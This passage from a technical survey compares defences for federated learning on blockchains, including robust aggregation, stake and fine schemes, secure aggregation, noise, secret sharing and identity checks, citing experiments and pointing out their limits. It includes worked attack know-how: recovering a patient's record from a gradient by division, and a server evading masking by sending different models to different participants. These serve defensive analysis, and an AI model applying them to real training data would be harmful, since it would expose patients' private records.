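Whatever rule the group picks, the squared error can reach a third of the honest variance with two attackers among ten participants, and twice the variance with four. Bareilles and colleagues also give what they describe as the first proof that multi-Krum is robust, although practitioners had preferred it to Krum for years. For two attackers among ten, their bounds put multi-Krum's worst-case squared error between 1.3 and 4.4 times the honest variance when it averages eight updates.

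### When honest participants have different data

These bounds scale with the differences between honest updates, which can be large in a consortium. In the earlier example, the gradients of hospitals A, B and C were 4, 2 and −1. All three hospitals were honest, but C's gradient would move the weight in the opposite direction from the other two. A filter that removes outliers would reject C's update, even though C holds 60% of the scans.

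Krum's original proof avoids this by assuming that all honest participants draw their data from the same source. It also requires honest gradients to lie close to the true one, typically within a sixth of the true gradient's length for ten participants and two attackers, according to Blanchard and colleagues' formula. Computing each gradient from more examples reduces this distance, but only by removing random noise, so it doesn't help if one hospital treats children and the others treat adults.

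Multi-Krum can discard honest updates and keep malicious ones, as a construction from Bareilles and colleagues' proofs shows. Suppose there are ten hospitals. Six honest hospitals send 0, two honest hospitals with unusual patients send −1, and two attackers send 0.99. The attackers' updates are slightly closer to the majority than the −1 updates are, so Multi-Krum, averaging eight updates, keeps the attackers' updates and discards the −1 updates. The honest average is −0.25, but Multi-Krum outputs about +0.25. Plain averaging of all ten updates would have given almost exactly 0.

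*Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) concludes that distance-based filters are "not applicable" when participants' data differ. This seems too strong as a general rule, since the amount of difference matters, but an experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) supports the concern for extreme cases. Each of ten honest workers held images of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine workers joined them. The experiment mixed each update with its neighbours, then applied rules including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. Training broke down before the Byzantine share reached a quarter, although existing theory had put the limit at a half.

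Another preliminary step, bucketing, averages the updates in small groups and then filters the group averages, which differ less from one another than the individual updates do. But according to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), groups of two can cut the tolerable share of attackers from a half to a quarter. If 20 hospitals form ten pairs, for example, five attackers in different pairs spoil half of the averages.

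### Adding an accuracy test

Another approach is to test each update on real data. *BlockDFL* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes a ledger without permanent servers that combines accuracy tests, Krum and a vote. In each round of the 2024 version, eight of the 50 participants act as aggregators, seven act as verifiers, and the other 35 train and send updates. The hash of the last block determines each round's roles. Participants with more stake, a score recorded on the ledger that operators can tie to money, are more likely to become aggregators or verifiers.

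1. Each aggregator draws 15 of the updates it has received, favouring senders with more stake.
2. It tests each one on a sample of its own data, picks five from the more accurate half, and averages them into a candidate.
3. The verifiers score the eight candidates with Krum and vote on them one at a time, in three stages modelled on PBFT. A candidate needs more than two thirds of the votes, which means five of the seven.
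4. If a candidate passes, everyone applies it, and the participants who contributed to it or voted for it gain stake. If none passes, the leader publishes an empty block and the model stays as it was.

Qin and colleagues prefer the accuracy test to Krum for the first selection. When participants hold different data, their honest updates can differ widely, which makes Krum less reliable. Poisoning makes a model confuse two particular classes, which differences in data don't usually do, so the accuracy test can still detect it.

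The BlockDFL experiments ran for 200 rounds on MNIST and 300 on CIFAR-10, with the data spread evenly in some runs and unevenly in others. Malicious trainers labelled the digit 1 as 7 in MNIST, and cats as dogs and deer as horses in CIFAR-10. Malicious aggregators chose the least accurate updates, and malicious verifiers voted the opposite way from honest ones. Without attackers and with evenly spread data, BlockDFL reached 99.29% accuracy on MNIST and 87.41% on CIFAR-10, against 99.28% and 87.84% for an ordinary central server. Its accuracy stayed fairly steady with up to 40% malicious participants, while the accuracy of plain averaging on a central server fell sharply. At 40%, almost none of the approved updates contained a poisoned contribution, except on unevenly spread CIFAR-10, where the share was slightly higher. Biscotti, an earlier ledger that applies Krum to the participants' updates,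 withstood 30% malicious participants on MNIST but less than 20% on CIFAR-10.

Malicious participants can also become verifiers, and 40% exceeds PBFT's one-third limit. Qin and colleagues explain that the system can still tolerate this share because neither side can approve a candidate without more than two thirds of the verifiers, and honest participants reach this threshold more often and so accumulate stake. In the first round, everyone has equal stake. If 20 of the 50 participants are malicious, a random group of seven verifiers contains at least five honest members about 41% of the time and at least five malicious ones about 8% of the time. In the remaining 51%, neither side can win and the block is likely to be empty.

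The one-third limit thus still applies to each vote. Seven verifiers can tolerate two malicious members; with more, the group usually stalls for a round. The 40% figure describes the participants at the start, before the attackers lose influence. In the early rounds, the attackers can still get poisoned candidates approved. The reported results come only from the last fifth of the rounds, after the system has had time to recover.

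The result depends on Qin and colleagues' assumption that participants with a lot of stake tend to behave well because they earn more from the rewards. Their simulated attackers misbehave from the first round and never build up much stake. Like tests of other reputation schemes, these tests leave out attackers who behave well until they have built up stake. They also leave out anyone who would gain more from a corrupted model than from the rewards.

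Krum's proof allows for two malicious candidates out of eight, so it doesn't cover the 40% case either, where an average of 3.2 aggregators would be malicious in the first round. The only poisoning attack tested was label swapping, which an accuracy test should catch because it causes mistakes on ordinary images. The test could miss a backdoor, which can leave accuracy on those images intact.

### Letting separate pools compete

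*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) tests a system against a backdoor attack. The system divides participants into separate pools. A coordinator in each pool combines its members' updates into a candidate model, and the blockchain adopts the candidate that does best on a public validation set. A malicious participant can therefore spoil only its own pool's candidate. This design comes from the earlier Proof of Federated Learning, which used plain averaging inside each pool. *Resilient Federated Chain* adds robust rules for combining updates within pools, such as Krum, and lets the group choose the measure used to compare candidates.

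The experiments used four image datasets, with 75 participants per round for 100 rounds. In the label-flipping attack, malicious participants trained on wrong labels. In the backdoor attack, they added a white box to the corner of some images and trained the model to give those images a chosen label. They also scaled up their updates so that plain averaging would produce almost exactly the attacker's model. The table gives CIFAR-10 results as percentages, averaged over the last ten rounds, with candidates competing on loss (the measure of error that training minimises).

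| System | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, labels flipped in one pool | Accuracy, labels flipped in all pools | Backdoor accuracy, one pool attacked | Backdoor accuracy, all pools attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central server, plain averaging | 97 | 12 | 12 | 75 | 94 |
| Pools, plain averaging | 96 | 96 | 20 | 72 | 84 |
| Central server, Krum | 83 | 83 | 84 | 59 | 59 |
| Pools, Krum | 84 | 84 | 84 | 60 | 59 |

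Pools with plain averaging work very well as long as one pool has no attackers, and they lower accuracy by only one percentage point. Once attackers are in every pool, nearly all the protection comes from Krum, and a single honest server running Krum does about as well as the blockchain. But Krum lowers accuracy by 13 points here even when nobody attacks. Pools help Krum more on some other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they raise its accuracy without an attack from 85% to 88%.

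The backdoor results are harder to interpret. García-Márquez and colleagues consider the attack a failure under Krum because the model's loss on backdoored images is high. They suggest that when the model does give the attacker's label, its confidence is low, so a confidence threshold would remove those answers. The figures don't establish this. When a model ranks the attacker's label first among ten classes, the usual loss for that image can't exceed about 2.3. The average loss was above 3, so much of it must come from images on which the backdoor didn't work, and the average is weak evidence of the model's confidence on the rest. García-Márquez and colleagues also give no backdoor accuracy for a model that nobody attacked, so it is difficult to tell how much of the 59% the attackers caused.

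The attack on all pools was also limited, because García-Márquez and colleagues made sure that at least one pool still met the conditions its robust rule requires. Their most realistic dataset gave each participant photographs of one celebrity and asked the model to detect smiles. With labels flipped in every pool, pools with Krum reached 88%, compared with 49% for pools with plain averaging. This result is encouraging for participants whose data differ moderately. However, the design adopts only one pool's model in each round, so patients whose hospitals are in other pools contribute nothing to that round. The choice of pool also depends on who chose the validation set.

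### Voting with fines

Filtering out a harmful update doesn't stop its sender from trying again. *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds a financial penalty. In its main test, each of 50 participants starts with 64 tokens. Every round, five random participants propose updates and the other 45 vote on whether to accept the average. Each voter tests the average on its own private data and accepts it if the score is at least 95% of the previous round's. If most voters reject it, the model stays unchanged and all five proposers lose the tokens they deposited. Voters in the minority forfeit their deposits to those in the majority. Participants who run out of tokens have to leave.

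Dong and colleagues predicted loan defaults with evenly spread data and diagnosed diseases from chest X-rays with unevenly spread data. Malicious proposers trained on wrong labels while keeping their weights close to the last aggregate. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

| Malicious participants | Loans, plain averaging | Loans, with votes and fines | X-rays, plain averaging | X-rays, with votes and fines |
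|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Without attackers, plain averaging scored 0.975 and 0.695, so the votes and fines preserved most of that performance. Dong and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the participants are malicious and that the blockchain is secure.

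In these comparisons, the malicious participants always voted honestly. Dong and colleagues justify this by calculating that a dishonest voter loses an average of about 0.31 of its deposit per vote, assuming every possible share of malicious voters is equally likely. This shows that lying is a poor way to earn tokens, but someone who wants to ruin a competitor's model might accept the loss. The 5% tolerance also allows a gradual attack, because each round is judged against the one before. Ten accepted rounds at the limit would reduce a score to about 60% of where it started, unless honest training repaired the damage in between.

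The more serious problem is that honest participants are fined too. If 20 of the 50 participants are malicious, an honest proposer has only an 11% chance of being grouped with four other honest proposers. The voters see only the average, so when they reject it, all five pay the fine. In the X-ray test, the deposit was 32 tokens, and two rejections without a reward in between would take a participant's entire balance. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that large deposits remove honest participants when there are many attackers, and that small deposits slow training.

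Honest voters can lose money as well. As in FL-PBFT, a model can work for most hospitals but do badly on one hospital's patients. Here, the hospital that correctly votes against the model also loses its deposit to the others. If this keeps happening, the hospital has to leave, and the consortium loses the data it most lacked. The X-ray test probably understates this risk, because Dong and colleagues kept only the ten most common diseases so that every participant could have examples of each.

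BlockDFL penalises participants less harshly, since it withholds rewards instead of taking deposits. An honest hospital with unusual data can keep participating, although aggregators select its updates less often as others gain stake. A consortium could be more lenient still and fine members only for offences it can prove, such as signing two different updates for the same round. If an update only fails a filter, the replicas could leave it out of that round's average without penalising the sender.

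## Keeping updates private when several servers see them

A replica needs the individual updates to check their average, so in designs that recompute the aggregate, every replica reads every participant's update. Some ledgers also store those updates permanently. A hospital that was worried about one server inspecting its updates now has to worry about at least four. If each replica independently has a 5% chance of leaking the updates, the chance of at least one leak is about 19% with four replicas and 30% with seven.

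PBFT does not keep updates private, because a dishonest replica can copy everything it receives even if it loses every vote. Copying also leaves no conflicting signatures, so the methods for proving who cheated won't expose it.

### How an update can reveal the data behind it

A server that sees a gradient can sometimes recover the training data from it with one division per value. Suppose hospital A computes a gradient from a single patient's record, which lists an age of 60 and a blood pressure of 140. Each unit in the first layer of its neural network multiplies these inputs by weights, adds the products and a number called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the result is positive, the gradient for each weight equals the gradient for the bias times the matching input. If the bias gradient is 0.02, the two weight gradients are 1.2 and 2.8, and dividing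 them by 0.02 gives the patient's age and blood pressure, 60 and 140.

*No More Guessing* explains that when an update covers many patients, the same division gives a weighted mix of the records that produced a positive result, which the attacker then has to separate. The paper cites earlier attacks that separated up to 200 records at a time just by reading updates, provided each record has more inputs than the update has records.

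A server that can also alter the model can reconstruct private records more easily. For example, it can make one unit respond only to patients over 60 and another only to patients over 65, so that the difference between their gradients comes from the patients in between. An earlier attack recovered up to 1,024 images from one batch in ten rounds by narrowing such ranges. The attack in *No More Guessing* also checks whether a range contains exactly one record, so the attacker knows which reconstructions are correct.

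Images are harder to recover if the server only reads updates. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested the usual attack in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. The attacker starts with random noise, calculates the gradient this fake image would produce, and adjusts the image until its gradient matches the real one. The team attacked five recent network designs trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and made the attack easier by using one image per update and supplying the correct label. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the best reconstruction, from Swin-T, scored 0.387 and showed rough shapes and colours. The worst, from ViT-B/16, scored 0.017 and was almost pure noise.

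They conclude that such reconstruction is improbable in modern image systems. But they exclude servers that tamper with the model and attackers who have learned what typical data look like, and they do not settle the question for other kinds of data. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that attacks now also target language models and use information gathered over several rounds. Multi-round attacks matter for a ledger that stores every round.

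Valadi and colleagues also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might expose patient data, and the project did not continue. Its models used tabular data, so the results on images give little reason to think that sharing their weights was safe.

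### Adding up numbers that nobody can read

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the updates without learning any one of them. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, or mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so it cancels in the sum. If participant $i$ holds the value $v_i$ and shares the mask $s_{ij}$ with participant $j$, it sends

$$y_i = v_i + \sum_{j > i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j < i} s_{ji}.$$

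In the hospital example, A, B and C contribute 0.16, 0.54 and 1.26 to the average of 1.96. Suppose A and B share the mask 5, A and C share 3, and B and C share 7. Then A sends 0.16 + 5 + 3 = 8.16, B sends 0.54 − 5 + 7 = 2.54, and C sends 1.26 − 3 − 7 = −8.74. These add up to 1.96. Real masks are random whole numbers from a huge range, and totals wrap around when they leave that range, so a masked number reveals nothing about the update inside it.

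Masking suits a ledger that needs only plain averages. All the replicas can read the masked numbers, add them and vote on the total. A leader can't drop C unnoticed, because A's and B's masked numbers alone add up to 10.70, which is obviously wrong.

The same thing happens if C really loses its connection, so practical protocols let the others reveal the masks they shared with C. But if C's number has already reached the ledger, anyone can recover C's update by computing −8.74 + 3 + 7 = 1.26. The best-known protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, prevents this by adding a second mask to each update.

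When there are few participants, the sum itself reveals information about their updates. Hospital A can subtract its own 0.16 and learn that B and C together contributed 1.80. With only two hospitals, A would learn the other's update exactly.

### Defeating the masks with different models

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a server can get around the masks by sending the real model to its target and a different one to everyone else. The attack works regardless of how good the cryptography is or how many participants there are.

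The server can isolate hospital C's gradient by sending C the real model and sending A and B a copy with every weight and bias set to zero. The units in that copy output zero for every patient, and the gradients are also zero, apart from a negligible part in the last layer. A and B therefore contribute 0, while C contributes 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6. The masks still cancel, and the server divides −0.6 by C's share of the data, 0.6, to get C's gradient of −1. It can then try to reconstruct C's data, and target another hospital in the next round.

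A and B would notice that their gradients had vanished. A subtler version of the attack manipulates the gradients of just two of the model's parameters. The server trains the target's copy so that these two receive a gradient only if a particular record is in the target's data, and it disables them in everyone else's copy. The summed gradients for those parameters then show, for example, whether a certain patient's scan is in C's data. In tests on three sets of small images, this was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128. It never missed an image that was there, but similar images sometimes caused false positives. The attacker must already have the record and other data of the same type.

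### What one certified model hash prevents

A ledger can block both versions of the attack, because the replicas approve one model per round and record its hash. Hospitals A and B check the model they receive against the quorum certificate and refuse to train if the two don't match. Pasquini and colleagues propose a similar check without a ledger, where participants exchange signed hashes of their models. This requires an extra round of messages. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, also recommends checking that everyone has the same model.

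However, C can't protect itself by checking the model it receives. In the first version of the attack, that model is the real one, so C's privacy depends on whether A and B check theirs.

A second remedy from Pasquini and colleagues closes this gap by having each member of a pair derive the mask from their shared secret and the model it received. If A and C have different models, their masks no longer cancel and the sum is meaningless. This adds no round of messages, and it would still work if $t + 1$ faulty replicas split the group and certified two models for the same round.

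Neither remedy helps if everyone receives the same harmful model, as Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge. The hashes then match and the masks cancel, so the server can still learn whether any hospital's data include a certain record, although it can no longer single out C. It could in principle also use specially prepared units, like those in *No More Guessing*, to extract whole records from the sum, but this would not show which hospital they came from.

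Recomputation helps protect privacy because a leader can't insert altered parameters if honest replicas derive each new model from the previous one and the recorded updates. Designs that vote on accuracy instead, such as FL-PBFT and LiteChain, lack this protection. The starting model is a weak point in every design, since no earlier updates exist from which to recompute it. The members could generate its random weights from a number they choose jointly.

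### Why a filter can't work on masked updates

Masks hide harmful updates as well as honest ones. In an earlier example, hospital A brought the shared weight to zero by sending −18, which contributes −1.8 to the average. With masks, it sends −1.8 + 5 + 3 = 6.20 instead of the honest 8.16, and neither number looks suspicious. Krum can't help, because the distances between masked numbers don't show how far apart the updates are. Masks also prevent BlockFLA from searching for whoever planted a backdoor.

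*Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses masks that hide gradients but still allow them to be filtered. A central server rejects gradients that point away from one it computes on a small clean dataset. It later publishes masked gradients on a blockchain so that customers can repeat the test. But the server sees all the real gradients and creates the masks, so the participants must trust it completely.

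The masks for the filter test also look weak. Each mask multiplies all of a gradient's entries by the same secret number and flips some of the signs. The secret number cancels when an attacker divides one entry by another, so in the single-patient example anyone reading the blockchain could still recover 60 and 140.

### Adding noise before sending

In SPDL, where all the nodes exchange gradients directly, Xu and colleagues have each node add random noise to its gradient first. The aim is differential privacy, which means that changing one record in a node's data should barely affect what an observer sees. Formally, if the datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record, then for any set $S$ of possible results

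$$\Pr[\text{result from } D \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\text{result from } D' \in S] + \delta.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.4$ and a negligible $\delta$, changing a record can make a result at most about 1.5 times as likely. The noise for each weight comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of at least

$$\sigma = \frac{C\,T\,\eta\,\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon},$$

where $C$ is the most that one record can change the gradient, $T$ is the number of rounds and $\eta$ is the step size. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this comes to about $13\,CT\eta$ at $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $132\,CT\eta$ at $\epsilon = 0.04$.

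The participants have to add the noise themselves, because a malicious server could skip that step, as Pasquini and colleagues point out. Noise added this way protects a hospital even if all the replicas collude or someone publishes the ledger. The replicas can still recompute and filter the noisy gradients, and adding the noise takes almost no computing time.

The noise reduces accuracy, and Krum makes the loss worse because noise makes honest updates differ more. The proof by Xu and colleagues that Krum still works requires the true gradient to be more than $3\sqrt{2}\,b^{3/2}$ times as long as the typical noise, where $b$ is the number of Byzantine nodes. That factor is about 4 with one Byzantine node, 12 with two, and 62 with six, the most their system allows among 20 nodes. In their tests on digit images, the two values of $\epsilon$ worked about equally well with ten nodes, but with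 20 nodes the stricter one led to more errors.

It is hard to tell how much privacy the nodes in these tests had, because the steps that Xu and colleagues list include no cap on how much a single record can change a gradient. Without such a cap, $C$ may have no fixed value.

### Sharing each update among a committee

Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that are useless until enough of them come together. To share 1.6 among three committee members so that any two can recover it, hospital A picks a random slope, say 3, and takes the line $1.6 + 3x$. It gives the members the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 4.6, 7.6 and 10.6. Any two points determine the line and therefore its height at zero, 1.6. One point alone fits every possible starting height. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around, as with masks.)

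Hospital B shares its update, 1.8, using a line with a slope of −2, and C shares its update, 2.1, using a line with a slope of 1. Each member adds up the three shares it holds. The totals, 7.5, 9.5 and 11.5, lie on a line that starts at 5.5, the sum of the three updates, although no member has seen any individual update.

*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea to filter updates without a permanent server. Each round works as follows.

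1. The participants draw a random committee. They all commit to random bits before anyone reveals them, so nobody can pick bits to suit the others'.
2. Each participant trains and puts its update into a restricted form that limits the harm it can do.
3. It sends one share to each committee member and proves, without revealing the update, that the update has the allowed form.
4. The committee computes the aggregate from the shares, and participants accept the result that most members send.

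Most of the filtering comes from restricting the form of the updates. In one version, a participant reports only whether each weight should go up or down, so an attacker gets one vote per weight and can't send a large value such as −18. The committee checks that a reported value $x$ is 0 or 1 by computing $x(1 - x)$ from the shares and confirming that the result is zero. Another version keeps the change to each weight within a fixed range.

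With 1,000 participants and 100,000 weights, aggregation in the up-or-down version took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. The fixed-range version took about 30 times as long. In tests with ten attackers among 50 participants, it still finished sooner because it needed far fewer rounds, and it reached the highest accuracy. Franzese and colleagues found that the time grows in proportion to both the number of participants and the number of weights. If that holds, ten hospitals training a network with 1.66 million weights would need around 8 seconds per round with the up-or-down version and 4 minutes with the fixed-range version.

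These tests used a committee of 46, which keeps the chance of a dishonest majority below one in a trillion if about 10% of all participants are malicious. If a third were malicious, keeping the chance that low would require a committee of roughly 400. A small consortium can put everyone on the committee instead, but more than half of its members must then be honest.

If the committee is a PBFT group, the members can set the threshold so that $t$ replicas learn nothing about an update but $t + 1$ can rebuild it. In a group of four, two replicas would then have to collude to leak an update, instead of one acting alone. But the replicas hold different shares, so they can no longer check the aggregate by all computing the same sum. Participants must also encrypt any shares they put on the ledger, or a single replica could collect enough to read the update.

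A vote is still useful for setting a deadline for committing to shares. *EByFTVeS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on earlier designs that combine secret sharing with Byzantine agreement. A malicious participant waits until the honest ones have revealed their contributions, then makes up shares tailored to a particular victim. The false shares pass the usual checks and can get past a similarity filter. The paper proposes that the aggregate include only shares that participants committed to before a vote closed the round.

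### Letting two servers compare updates

Krum needs the distances between updates, and computing them means multiplying shared numbers, which is harder than adding them. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, do this with two servers. Each participant splits its update into two random-looking numbers, such as 1.6 = 9.6 − 8.0, and sends one to each server. To multiply two shared values $x$ and $y$, the servers use random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product, all prepared in advance and split in the same way. They reveal to each other only $x - a$ and $y - b$, and then use the identity

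$$xy = ab + (x - a)\,b + (y - b)\,a + (x - a)(y - b).$$

Both servers now know the two differences and already hold shares of every other quantity, so each can compute its part of the answer alone.

The second server learns the squared distances, which for the three hospitals are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.09, and uses them to decide which updates count. The first server learns only the aggregate. The result is the same as under the ordinary rule. Participants upload up to twice as much data. In a simulation with five participants and 1.2 million weights, the extra time was moderate.

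For a model with a single weight, the distances nearly reveal the updates, since anyone who knows that A's update is 1.6 can narrow the other two to two possible pairs of values. He and colleagues argue that the distances reveal little about a large network, which seems right. Krum's output is a bigger leak because it is one participant's complete update. The second server knows whose update Krum selected, so it can link the update to that participant if it obtains the published model. Multi-Krum avoids this by averaging several updates.

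The more serious weakness is that He and colleagues assume both servers follow the protocol. The first server could announce a false aggregate without being detected. Later systems make similar comparisons with stronger checks on the shares. Li and colleagues cite BEAR, which computes Krum's distances, and RFLPA, which compares the directions of updates, but they add that the multiplications involved make such systems slow.

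| Method | Who could recover an exact update | Possible filter | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks tied to one model | All the other participants together | None | Recovering from lost connections |
| Noise, Xu and colleagues | Nobody | Any rule, applied to noisy updates | Lower accuracy |
| Committee, Franzese and colleagues | More than half of the committee | Limits on each update | More computing, and an honest majority |
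| Two servers, He and colleagues | The two servers together | Rules based on distances | Up to twice the upload, and trust in both servers |

A consortium that doesn't expect its members to poison the model can use masks with a certified model hash, which takes little computation and lets every replica check the sum. For a consortium that needs a filter, limiting each update on shares seems better than a private version of Krum, because it avoids computing distances and doesn't publish one hospital's update. The finished model can still reveal information about the training data, as Franzese and colleagues point out. Of these methods, only noise reduces that leak, so a consortium that plans to release its model may also need noise.

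## Who runs the servers, and how many must be honest

PBFT, the proofs of guilt and the committees that hold secret shares all limit how many members may be dishonest. None of them can check that the real number stays within the limit. That depends on four things a consortium takes for granted when it calls its blockchain permissioned:

1. Someone admits the members and issues their keys honestly.
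2. The replicas fail independently of one another.
3. The network eventually delivers messages.
4. Someone acts on evidence of guilt.

### How these assumptions fail

Whoever issues the keys can defeat the arrangement alone. If an IT contractor generates the keys for four hospitals' replicas and keeps copies, it can sign for all four, and the ledger will show a unanimous vote. An honest issuer can also admit two clinics without noticing that one company owns both.

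Several replicas are safer than one server when they fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any given replica. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the attacker has about a 1.4% chance of taking over two or more replicas out of four, and about a 0.4% chance of taking over three or more out of seven. If every replica runs the same software and the attacker has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in it, the chance of losing the whole group is 5%, the same as for a single server.

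Shared hosting has a similar effect. A cloud provider that runs three of seven replicas can stop the training with one outage. If it can also access the keys on its machines, it can make the honest replicas accept conflicting results, and if it ran five of the seven, it could certify a false average. A consortium should therefore count the replicas that each owner, host and administrator controls, and keep each count at $t$ or below.

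Under this rule, a small consortium of three hospitals can't protect itself against one dishonest member by buying more machines. However the hospitals divide $3t + 1$ replicas, at least one of them gets $t + 1$ or more. They need a fourth independent organisation. If four hospitals ran seven replicas, with three hospitals running two each and the fourth running one, two dishonest hospitals would still control at least three replicas, one more than the group tolerates.

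Replicas that are down for maintenance also count towards $t$, so in a group of four, one dishonest replica can halt training whenever an honest one is offline. LF Decentralized Trust gives four as the minimum for Fabric's Byzantine-tolerant ordering service but recommends at least seven for production.

An attacker can exploit the network assumption without breaking into any replica. Keeping two of four hospitals offline stops the training until the attack ends.

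Members of a small group may also prefer to overlook proof of cheating, because expelling the cheater harms those who remain. IA-CCF leaves punishment to an outside enforcer, but this doesn't remove the harm. If hospital C is expelled for cheating, the others lose 60% of their data. They are also left with three replicas, too few to tolerate a dishonest member, so the consortium has to find a replacement before it can vote safely again.

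### Checking who the participants are

Participants need checking too, because someone who registers ten fake hospitals can outvote the real ones under any robust aggregation rule, which is called a Sybil attack. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) proposes a defence based on the licences hospitals already hold.

1. A hospital shows its licence to an issuer, such as a health ministry. The issuer signs a credential that ties the hospital's blockchain address to an issue time and an expiry date.
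2. A registry, which is a program on the blockchain, checks the credential and adds the address to its list.
3. In each round, the hospital trains the model, records the hash of its update in the registry, and sends the update itself to a central server. The registry rejects hashes from addresses that aren't on the list.
4. The server combines only the updates that match an accepted hash.

Credentials are public once they are on the blockchain, so anyone could resubmit an old one after the issuer revokes it. The registry prevents this by accepting only credentials issued after the latest revocation.

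Tertulino and colleagues divided records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals. The task was to predict which patients had died in hospital. The training runs used a simpler registry, in which the issuer adds addresses to the list directly. Starting in round 10 of 50, fake participants tried to join. In the test shown below, they trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. A score of 1 means the model ranks patients perfectly by risk, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

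| Defence | 5 fakes, 10 hospitals | 10 fakes, 10 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Identity check, then plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median and Krum work while the fakes are a minority and fail completely when fakes make up half of the participants. A defence called FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose updates are too alike, kept its score at 0.892 against ten of these fakes. But its score fell to 0.464 against only five fakes that sent large, varied random updates, because the honest hospitals' updates were then more alike than the fakes' updates.

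The identity check's results follow from its design, since an update that never enters the average can't affect it. The tests mainly confirm that the program works, as it rejected all 15,785 hashes that fake participants submitted during training.

The identity check gives no protection against a real hospital that cheats. With the check and plain averaging, the average score over three runs fell to 0.746 when the largest hospital reversed its own outcomes, and to 0.411 when the two largest did. Replacing plain averaging with the median kept the scores at 0.894 and 0.893. Tertulino and colleagues recommend combining the identity check with a robust rule such as the median. This seems right, because the rule depends on attackers being a minority and the check keeps them in the minority.

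The security proof assumes that the issuer is honest, that nobody can forge signatures or hashes, that the blockchain keeps its records intact and eventually accepts valid entries, and that the server follows the protocol. The last assumption matters most here because members can see which updates the server was supposed to use but can't tell whether it averaged them correctly. A consortium that distrusts its server would still need replicas to repeat the calculation.

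Tertulino and colleagues also point out that the issuer could sign ordinary certificates for the server to check at each connection. These would keep out fake hospitals just as well and cost almost nothing. The blockchain's advantage is that every member can see who was admitted and when the issuer revoked a credential. They conclude that certificates are the better choice if the members trust one operator. They tested the registry on a local machine and two public test networks, but not on a permissioned blockchain.

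### Letting a small committee vote for everyone

When hundreds of devices take part, having all of them vote on every update takes too many messages. BFLC, a design from 2020, has a committee evaluate the updates instead. The other nodes train and send their updates to the committee. Each member tests every update on its own data, and the update's score is the median of the members' results. Updates that score well enough go on the blockchain. Once enough have arrived, the committee averages them, and the nodes that sent accepted updates become candidates for the next committee.

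BFLC's designers argue that a bad update needs support from more than half of the committee. If the first committee has an honest majority, they reason, it will reject harmful updates, so their senders can't get elected. This argument doesn't cover attackers who send good updates until they hold enough seats. For that case, the designers calculate that, in a network of 1,000, the attack has a notable chance of success only when more than half the participants are malicious. Their calculation sets the committee's size as a share of all participants, and it would be much less reassuring for a committee of a few members.

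In BFLC, a committee scores each model update. A simulation of BFLC had 900 devices learn to recognise handwritten characters. Without attackers, accuracy was between 89.3% and 90.0%, compared with 90.0% to 90.4% for a central server. When colluding committee members gave high scores to malicious updates, BFLC withstood a larger share of attackers than taking the median of the updates did. But the malicious updates were random noise, which is easy to detect. The underlying blockchain also used PBFT, which tolerates faulty or malicious nodes only if they make up less than a third of the total.

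*PIRATE* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) divides the work among many committees that run in parallel, a technique called sharding. It assigns nodes to committees at random. Each committee combines some of its members' gradients with the result it received from a neighbouring committee, uses HotStuff to agree on the new partial aggregate, and passes it on. After enough steps around the ring of committees, every node has the full aggregate. PIRATE replaces some committee members after a number of rounds, so that an attacker who corrupts nodes slowly can't take control of a committee.

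PIRATE arranges its committees in a ring, and each committee accepts its neighbour's result if enough of the neighbour's members signed it. One committee with too many dishonest members can therefore corrupt the total, and one that stalls can hold up all the others. PIRATE also uses threshold signatures, so an investigator would have trouble identifying the members responsible for a split.

PIRATE doesn't remove the central authority either. A central component decides which nodes may join, based on their computing power, connection and past behaviour, and evicts those with low scores. Zhou and colleagues list decentralising this component as an open problem. Their prototype ran on one mini PC, where simulated nodes exchanged blocks of data instead of real gradients. The comparison with LearningChain included no malicious nodes. These tests support their claims about speed and storage but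 provide no evidence about security.

Later systems keep the committee but choose its members differently. BlockDFL favours nodes with more stake, while LiteChain gives each cluster of devices one seat.

### The risk of drawing a bad committee

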